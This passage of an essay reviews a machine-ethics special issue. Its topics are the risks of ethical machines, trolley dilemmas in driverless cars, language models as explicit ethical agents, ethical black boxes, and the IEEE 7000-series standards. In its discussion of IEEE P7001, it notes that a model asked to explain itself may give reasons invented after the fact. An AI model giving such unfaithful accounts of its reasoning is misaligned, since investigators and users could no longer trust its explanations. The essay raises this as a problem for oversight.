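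The third risk is that people will create machines to which they have moral obligations. Philosophers distinguish moral agents, whom others can hold responsible, from moral patients, whose interests others must respect. A baby is a patient but not an agent. Cave and colleagues suggest that the capacities that make something an agent may also be enough to make it a patient. On a Kantian view, for example, a machine capable of autonomous practical reasoning might have a dignity that forbids using it as a mere tool. People might then have to respect its right not to be switched off, or even give it a vote, which would be very disruptive if the economy depended on such machines.

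Cave and colleagues' own definition of ethical reasoning weakens this argument. They define it as processing information to solve an ethical problem, which requires neither consciousness nor feeling, and they think it unlikely that the machines of 2018 could suffer. If suffering is what matters, a machine that reasons about ethics is no more likely to be a moral patient than one that reasons equally well about logistics, so the risk would apply to advanced AI in general. People might still mistake an ethical machine for a moral patient, especially if it seemed to care about them. The Andersons think it wrong for designers to encourage this mistake in the very young, the elderly or the disabled.

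Finally, people might lose their own capacity for moral judgement. Cave and colleagues draw on the writer Tim Harford's account of the "automation paradox", which has three parts:

- Automatic systems hide incompetence by correcting people's mistakes.
- People lose skills that they no longer practise. Harford's example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed after its pilots responded poorly to a stall.
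- The systems tend to fail in unusual or difficult situations, so people have to take over when the task is hardest.

In a hospital where robots decide when to press a patient to take medicine, nurses might never learn to make that judgement, and would then face only the cases the robot could not handle. Cave and colleagues also describe an extreme case in which machines take over so many complex decisions that people no longer know what it would mean for the machines to fail.

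The obvious reply is to use machines as advisers. Cave and colleagues compare such an adviser to a pocket calculator. It might tell a diner that ordering a steak is inconsistent with a commitment to fight climate change, but leave the choice to the diner. The Andersons recommend keeping people in charge wherever the ethics is in dispute. This protects human authority, but it could make the third part of the paradox worse. If machines take all the settled cases, people will get less practice at making ethical decisions and will still have to make the hardest ones.

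Cave and colleagues conclude that there are good initial reasons to pursue machine ethics, but that these are not enough unless researchers can reduce the risks or regulators restrict automated moral reasoning to low-risk settings. Such a restriction would remove much of the benefit, because their best examples of moral complexity come from healthcare, where the stakes are often high.

### The trolley problem and driverless cars

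In the trolley problem, a runaway tram will kill several people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Public debate often assumes that a driverless car must be able to solve such dilemmas. The editors mention the 2018 Moral Machine experiment, which asked people whom a driverless car should spare and found that their answers differed significantly between cultures.

Winfield and colleagues argue that the trolley problem should not influence the design of driverless cars or any other autonomous system. Their first reason is technical. A car would have to perceive both outcomes reliably and choose between them in a fast-moving scene, which they considered far beyond the state of the art in 2019. Their second reason is political. Even if engineers could build such a car, society would have to agree on its rules, because society would share responsibility for the people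 the car killed. Brookings' *The folly of trolleys* adds that the problem distracts people from how autonomous cars work and how much influence humans have over the cars' decisions.

The editors still think the trolley problem is useful in research. A researcher can infer a general principle from people's verdicts on it, then change the details to test whether the principle still predicts their verdicts.

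In June 2017, an ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport ministry stated that, in an unavoidable accident, a car must not distinguish between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. It also prohibited offsetting victims against one another, but allowed that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. The editors describe this as a ruling of the federal government, although it was a guideline from an expert body.

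*The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2019) deals with something close to the difference between choosing victims and reducing injuries in general. It starts from the aim, shared by everyone, that driverless cars should save lives. Its "statistical trolley dilemma" concerns who benefits and who bears the remaining risk. A car that keeps a little further from a lorry on one side may pass a little closer to a cyclist on the other. This hardly matters on any one journey, but over millions of journeys it affects how many cyclists and how many passengers die.

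Ordinary design already raises this problem. A bull bar, a rigid metal guard on the front of a vehicle, protects the vehicle but makes a collision more dangerous for a pedestrian. The design shifts risk from one group to another, even though no driver has to choose a victim. The European Union introduced safety requirements for bull bars in 2005.

Engineers must choose where an automated car drives relative to other vehicles, and no position is neutral. Horasis' *The ethics of autonomous driving* describes a survey in which researchers in Ingolstadt asked people in Germany where an automated car should drive between two other vehicles. In the scenario, the risk of a collision depended only on distance, and any collision would kill everyone involved. Driving in the middle gave the lowest total risk of an accident. But if the vehicle on the left carries four people and the one on the right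 carries one, moving slightly to the right lowers the expected number of deaths while raising the risk to the person on the right.

The technical objection does not apply here, since the car does not have to recognise a dilemma in a fraction of a second. Winfield and colleagues accept that the trolley problem has value "at a statistical level", which conflicts with their claim that it should not influence design, because lane position is part of the design. Their objection holds only against cars that would pick victims in an emergency. The statistical dilemma also gives little reason to build explicit agents, since people can settle the trade-off in advance and build in the answer, which makes the car an implicit agent.

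### The 2019 forecast and today's language models

The editors reasonably said that they knew of no explicit ethical agent in real-world use in 2019, since the known examples were a handful of laboratory prototypes. Their claim that such machines were "neither inevitable nor imminent" now looks doubtful because of large language models. In March 2023, the AI company Anthropic released Claude, a language model that it had trained using a written list of principles.

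Such training is now common. Anthropic's current constitution for Claude mostly explains values that the model should weigh against each other, and adds a short list of absolute prohibitions. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out whose instructions a model should follow when they conflict, along with rules and defaults for its behaviour. Both companies use these documents to train models that many people consult about their health, work and families.

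There is a good case that these language models are explicit ethical agents. Moor expects such an agent to handle varied situations and conflicting principles. The robots of 2019 each handled a narrow range of situations, whereas a language model can discuss a patient who refuses medicine and then a friend who asks for help with a lie. It can also give reasons, which Sharkey found Winfield's robots could not do. Discussing such cases means applying broad values to situations that no one listed in advance, which is the task Cave and colleagues had in mind when they described moral complexity.

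The models probably also pass Dyrkolbotn and colleagues' stricter test, because a theory of ethics partly predicts what they do and nobody can guarantee that they will follow that theory.

The argument against is about what happens inside the model. Moor describes explicit agents as "acting from ethics, not merely according to ethics". Alejandro Rosas, another contributor to the joint reply, distinguishes implicit from explicit agents by who uses the principles. In an implicit agent, only the programmers use them, to derive rules that the machine follows. Training on a constitution could similarly give the model habits that fit the principles without the model consulting them. The model's stated reasons cannot settle the question, because they may be the just-so stories that Cave and colleagues warned about. Much of the Model Spec also concerns whose instructions take priority, and a machine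 can follow a chain of command without reasoning about ethics.

On Moor's account, then, the answer depends on facts about how the models work that researchers have not established. The editors' own definition requires only that ethical rules guide the machine in deciding how to act, and on that basis they counted their five robots as arguably explicit. Language models trained on written principles also meet this definition, so by that standard the forecast that explicit agents were not imminent was wrong. The claim that they were not inevitable may still have been right, since companies could have chosen not to build these models.

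The editors expected explicit agents to come, if at all, as robots or cars with added ethical functions. They mentioned chatbots only as an example of systems that could go wrong. But general-purpose chatbots became the first widely used candidates for explicit agents, and they make value imperialism a practical concern because one company's document now shapes the answers people receive in many countries. The editors also treated safeguards for explicit agents as less urgent than safeguards for implicit ones because they thought explicit agents were a long way off.

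## Governance of ethical machines and the IEEE standards

The safeguards for explicit agents come on top of a scheme that Winfield and colleagues propose for every autonomous system. They ask makers to presume that any such system is an ethical impact agent, because it would be foolhardy to assume that it has no ethical effects. The maker should then:

1. search for the ethical harms the system could cause, in an ethical risk assessment;
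2. redesign the system to reduce those risks, which turns it into an implicit ethical agent;
3. make it possible to find out how and why the system took a decision, and build in a recorder that securely logs its inputs, outputs and decisions.

If the system reasons about ethics, the editors add three more steps:

4. A panel of users, ethicists, lawyers and representatives of civil society examines its ethical rules or, if it learns, its training cases.
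5. The system logs every ethical decision, in a way that lets people understand the reasons for it.
6. During a probationary period, people review all of these decisions, perhaps on the same panel. Afterwards they investigate only accidents and near misses.

### Ethical risk assessment

The editors call risk assessment the "cornerstone" of ethical governance and take their method from a British Standard, BS 8611. Winfield and Winkle (2020), in *RoboTed*, describe BS 8611 as almost certainly the first explicitly ethical standard in robotics. Engineers already assess safety risks by listing hazards, judging how likely and how serious each one is, and deciding what to do about it. The standard extends this process to ethical harm, which it defines as anything likely to compromise psychological, societal or environmental well-being. It lists 20 ethical hazards, including deception, addiction,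 invasion of privacy and loss of employment, with advice on reducing each.

Winfield and Winkle try the method on an imaginary teddy bear with cameras for eyes, a chatbot and a child-minding mode that lets parents watch and speak through it. They rate each risk high, medium or low. A child might play with the bear obsessively, so they suggest that it should sometimes need to "sleep". A child might believe that the bear has feelings for her, so the chatbot should avoid phrases such as "I like you". Parents might come to rely on the child-minding mode, and Winfield and Winkle consider this so dangerous that they suggest removing the mode. A company that had advertised the mode would find this harder to accept than the other two changes.

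Winfield and Winkle admit that the method is subjective and finds only the harms that assessors imagine. Their own exercise found several that BS 8611 had missed, including weak security and the lack of a data log. No agreed measures exist for psychological hazards such as excessive trust. They therefore want designers to consult a varied group of users, bring in psychologists or social scientists, and repeat the assessment over the product's life. The British Standards Institution withdrew the 2016 edition of BS 8611 in March 2023. Its replacement, *Robots and robotic devices* (2023), has updated sections intended to help users identify ethical risks.

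### A care robot and its black box

Winfield and Marina Jirotka, a computer scientist at Oxford, named the recorder in the third step the ethical black box in 2017. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) gives a draft specification. The box stores time-stamped records of the robot's sensor data, motor commands and decisions, ideally with reasons for the decisions. Data flow only from the robot to the box, so the box cannot affect the robot's behaviour. When the memory is full, new records overwrite the oldest.

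In *Robot Accident Investigation*, Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020) imagine an investigation involving Rose, an elderly woman who lives with a robot. It fetches drinks, reminds her to take her medicine and is supposed to call for help if she falls. Under the editors' scheme, the robot's makers would have assessed the risks before delivery. They might have noticed that Rose's family would rely on the fall alarm and added a second way to raise it.

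In the story, Rose climbs on a chair to reach a cupboard and falls, and the robot raises no alarm. A neighbour finds her. The black box has no record of the fall, but its log for the previous 24 hours shows that the robot kept losing its connection to the hub that linked it to the flat's sensors. The robot had repeatedly asked Rose aloud for help with the connection, but she probably did not understand the problem. Its own sensors were also producing errors. The investigators attribute these to disinfectant, because the cleaner told them she wiped the robot down every week.

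They conclude that the robot did not cause the fall but failed in one of its main safety functions. They recommend adding a backup connection over the mobile network, sending fault reports to an engineer instead of Rose, and stopping use of the disinfectant.

The story is invented, so it illustrates the method without testing it. It shows why a log alone is not enough, because the investigators needed the cleaner's account to explain the faulty sensor data. As a better test, the group planned to stage three mock accidents with real robots and volunteers.

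If Rose's robot also decided whether to press her when she refused her medicine, it would need the extra safeguards for explicit agents. The panel would read the robot's rules or, if it learned from cases as the Andersons' robot does, those cases. During probation, the panel would review every refusal and the robot's response.

The log would have to include the robot's reasons, and *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) recommends recording the internal state of the part of the robot that governs its ethics. The 2022 draft specification makes most fields for operational data optional because robots differ in their sensors, but it also makes the field for the robot's decisions and reasons optional. A box could therefore conform to the draft without recording the information a panel most needs.

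The editors do not say how long probation should last or what would count as passing. A rare conflict might never come up during the trial, and a robot that continues to learn or receives new software may behave differently after it passes. It would make sense to repeat the probation after any substantial change. A panel could review every decision made by a few dozen care robots, but only a sample of those made by a chatbot with millions of users.

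### From Ethically Aligned Design to draft standards

The principle behind the third step comes from *Ethically Aligned Design*, the main document of an initiative on the ethics of autonomous systems that the IEEE Standards Association began in April 2016. More than 700 experts contributed to the series of reports, according to the IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*. The 2019 edition contains more than 150 issues and recommendations, and has eight general principles: human rights, well-being, control over personal data, effectiveness, transparency, accountability, awareness of misuse, and competence.

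In the special issue, Adamson, Havens and Chatila survey this work and argue that human values must drive the design of autonomous systems. Winfield and colleagues report that the paper includes a table of about 50 ethics-related activities within the IEEE.

Engineers cannot tell from such broad principles what to build, so the initiative also set up working groups to write standards. The editors name four drafts. P7000 describes a process for dealing with ethical concerns during design, and the others cover the values of transparency (P7001), privacy (P7002) and freedom from bias (P7003). The editors see these drafts, together with *Ethically Aligned Design*, as a method for building implicit ethical agents.

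### How P7001 measures transparency

Winfield chaired the group that wrote P7001. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) explain the draft in *IEEE P7001*, which defines transparency as a transfer of information from a system or its designers to a stakeholder. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of some action, decision or behaviour, and understandable to the stakeholder.

People need different information, so the draft treats five groups separately: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each group has its own scale from 0, no transparency, to 5, the most that is achievable. Level 1 generally requires what a well-designed system of 2021 already had or could easily add. The higher levels are meant to stretch designers, and some depend on unfinished research. For robots, two of the scales run roughly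 as follows:

| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A recording of the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | An interactive visualisation or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and motor outputs |
| 3 | An answer to "why did you just do that?" | A log in a standard format that also covers high-level decisions |
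| 4 | An answer to "what would you do if…?" | The reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools for visualising the log |

The investigators' levels are cumulative, so a robot at level 4 must also meet levels 1 to 3. The users' levels are not.

Transparency has no physical unit, and the group made it testable by turning each level into a yes-or-no question: does the system demonstrably have this feature? Winfield, Booth and colleagues apply the test to the imaginary teddy bear, assuming that its makers have added a data log:

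- **Users:** levels 1 and 2, because parents get a manual that covers the risks of addiction, deception and excessive trust, and there is an interactive guide online.
- **General public:** level 1, because the bear announces that it is a robot when it wakes.
- **Safety certifiers:** level 2, because it has a toy-safety certificate and its makers can show how they validated it.
- **Accident investigators:** level 2, because it logs inputs and outputs.
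- **Lawyers and expert witnesses:** level 2, because its makers have carried out an ethical risk assessment.

If the bear frightened a child, investigators could therefore find out what it did but not why. The editors' requirement that people be able to understand a machine's ethical decisions corresponds to level 4 for investigators.

A system complies with P7001 if it reaches level 1 for a single group, so a robot with only an adequate manual would qualify. Winfield, Booth and colleagues say that the claim "compliant with P7001" would therefore be misleading on its own, and that makers should report the level for each group. The draft does not set the levels a system must reach. That decision should follow from an ethical risk assessment, which brings back the subjectivity that the yes-or-no questions were supposed to avoid.

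They also acknowledge that the draft does not explain how to build any of the features, that explanations can make people trust a system too much, and that transparency can conflict with security and privacy. For instance, the bear's explanation of its behaviour might reveal something about the child who owns it.

### Can large neural networks comply?

P7001 covers robots and software, including chatbots. A company with a large language model could meet several of the standard's levels without much difficulty by publishing a manual and an interactive demonstration, and by logging every input, output and use of an outside tool.

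Levels that require reasons are harder to assess. A language model will nearly always produce an answer when asked "why did you just do that?", so it seems to pass level 3 for users. But the reasons it gives may be invented after the fact, in which case the answer does not meet the draft's definition of transparency. Level 4 for investigators has the same problem, since it requires a log of the real reasons. A yes-or-no question about whether a feature exists is not enough to establish that the reasons are real.

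Level 4 for users is easier to check. An examiner could ask the model what it would do if a patient refused medicine, then put it in that situation many times and count how often its behavior matched its answer.

Winfield, Booth and colleagues report that the working group discussed whether a neural network is transparent if people can inspect every part of it but cannot understand the behaviour that emerges. They leave the question open, but argue that an assessment is still worthwhile because it exposes such gaps. This is a reasonable defence of the standard as a way to describe neural networks, but it means accepting that they may not reach the upper levels. A separate IEEE project, the *Standard for Requirements and Classification of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems*, is meant to define when a system counts as partly or fully explainable.

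### Publication and use

All four drafts are now standards. IEEE (2021) published the process standard, IEEE 7000, in September. An organisation that follows it asks stakeholders which values matter to them, ranks those values, and traces each one to specific design requirements. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC adopted the standard in 2022.

IEEE (2022) published the transparency standard, IEEE 7001-2021, in March and the privacy standard in April. The privacy standard includes checklists that organisations can use to assess their own practices. The bias standard took longest, and IEEE (2025) published it in January. Horizon's *IEEE P70003 Standard on Algorithmic Bias is published!* reports that the work took seven years. The standard covers how to choose data for checking an algorithm for bias and how to set limits on where people should use the algorithm.

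IEEE lists all four as active and shows no revision in progress. Its newer projects deal with more recent systems. In March 2026, the IEEE Standards Association (2026) listed a project on trustworthy generative and agentic AI for businesses. Agentic AI carries out tasks as well as answering questions.

There is little public evidence that anyone uses the published standards. The IEEE Standards Association runs a certification programme, CertifAIEd, that covers transparency, accountability, bias and privacy. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* includes IEEE 7001, and Modulos, a Swiss company that sells AI compliance software, has announced support for the bias standard. These are signs of interest, but none includes a named product designed or assessed using the standards, and the worked examples in the P7001 paper are fictional.

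### The EU's own standards

The European Union's AI Act gives companies a stronger reason to follow standards. It sets legal requirements for high-risk AI systems, and a company that follows a "harmonised" standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the European Commission's request, and the presumption applies only once the Commission has cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal, so a robot maker does not get it by following IEEE 7001.

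The IEEE's work could still have fed into the European standards. Soler Garrido, Tolan and colleagues (2023), in *AI Watch*, a report from the Commission's research centre, compared eight IEEE documents with the proposed Act. They found the bias draft relevant and much further along than the equivalent from ISO and IEC. They valued P7001 for its guidance on logging decisions and internal events, but thought its highest levels might need experimental methods unsuitable for a harmonised standard. They praised IEEE 7000 for turning values into traceable requirements, but noted that it concentrates on early design and would need extending to cover a system's operation.

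CEN and CENELEC, the European bodies responsible for AI standards, are still writing most of their own. They adopted one on quality management on 12 July 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act*, 2026). A draft on logging went out for comment in May. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, explains that the draft works alongside an ISO/IEC standard on the same subject, which was also unfinished in June. The EU amended the AI Act in 2026, and it will take full effect in 2028. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only buy time.

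Something like the editors' recorder is becoming a legal requirement for high-risk systems in Europe, but through European and ISO/IEC standards rather than the IEEE's.

### Objections to voluntary standards

Companies can ignore a voluntary standard, and a survey in the special issue suggests that they often would. Winfield and colleagues report that many of the 124 engineers surveyed by Spiekermann, Korunovska and Langheinrich thought privacy and security were important, but did not enjoy working on them and struggled with their organisational environment. The survey did not ask about ethical machines, but an ethical risk assessment would give engineers more work of a similar kind, and publishing a standard does not give them the time or authority to do it. IEEE 7000 deals with part of this problem by involving managers as well as engineers.

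Another objection is that a company can follow a process faithfully and still build something harmful. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022) makes clear that IEEE 7000 gives no specific guidance on designing fair or privacy-protecting algorithms. Soler Garrido and colleagues also want technical specifications to go with it. The standard's defenders can reply that the process leaves a record, so if the company gives an auditor access, the auditor can see where it dropped a value that its users ranked highly.

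The editors never meant voluntary standards to be sufficient. They call for "strong regulatory frameworks" for the machines whose ethical failures would matter most, and many of those frameworks did not exist in 2019. But making standards part of the law raises the question of who gets to write them. Corporate Europe Observatory, a civil society group, complained to the European Ombudsman about the transparency and inclusiveness of the EU's process for AI standards. In November 2026, the ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more openness (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The same question applies to the IEEE's working groups, but it matters less while nobody has to follow their standards. The IEEE also makes all four standards free, whereas BSI sells BS 8611 for £232.

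In their opinion piece in the issue, Wallach and Marchant start from the need for coordination and propose an agile model of national and international governance, in which "governance coordinating committees" would oversee emerging technologies. The case for coordination has grown stronger since 2019 because the IEEE, ISO and IEC, and the European bodies have all been writing standards on overlapping subjects. A committee could show a manufacturer which standards to follow and identify what they all omit. But unless a regulator backed it, the committee, like the IEEE, could not make a company assess its robots.
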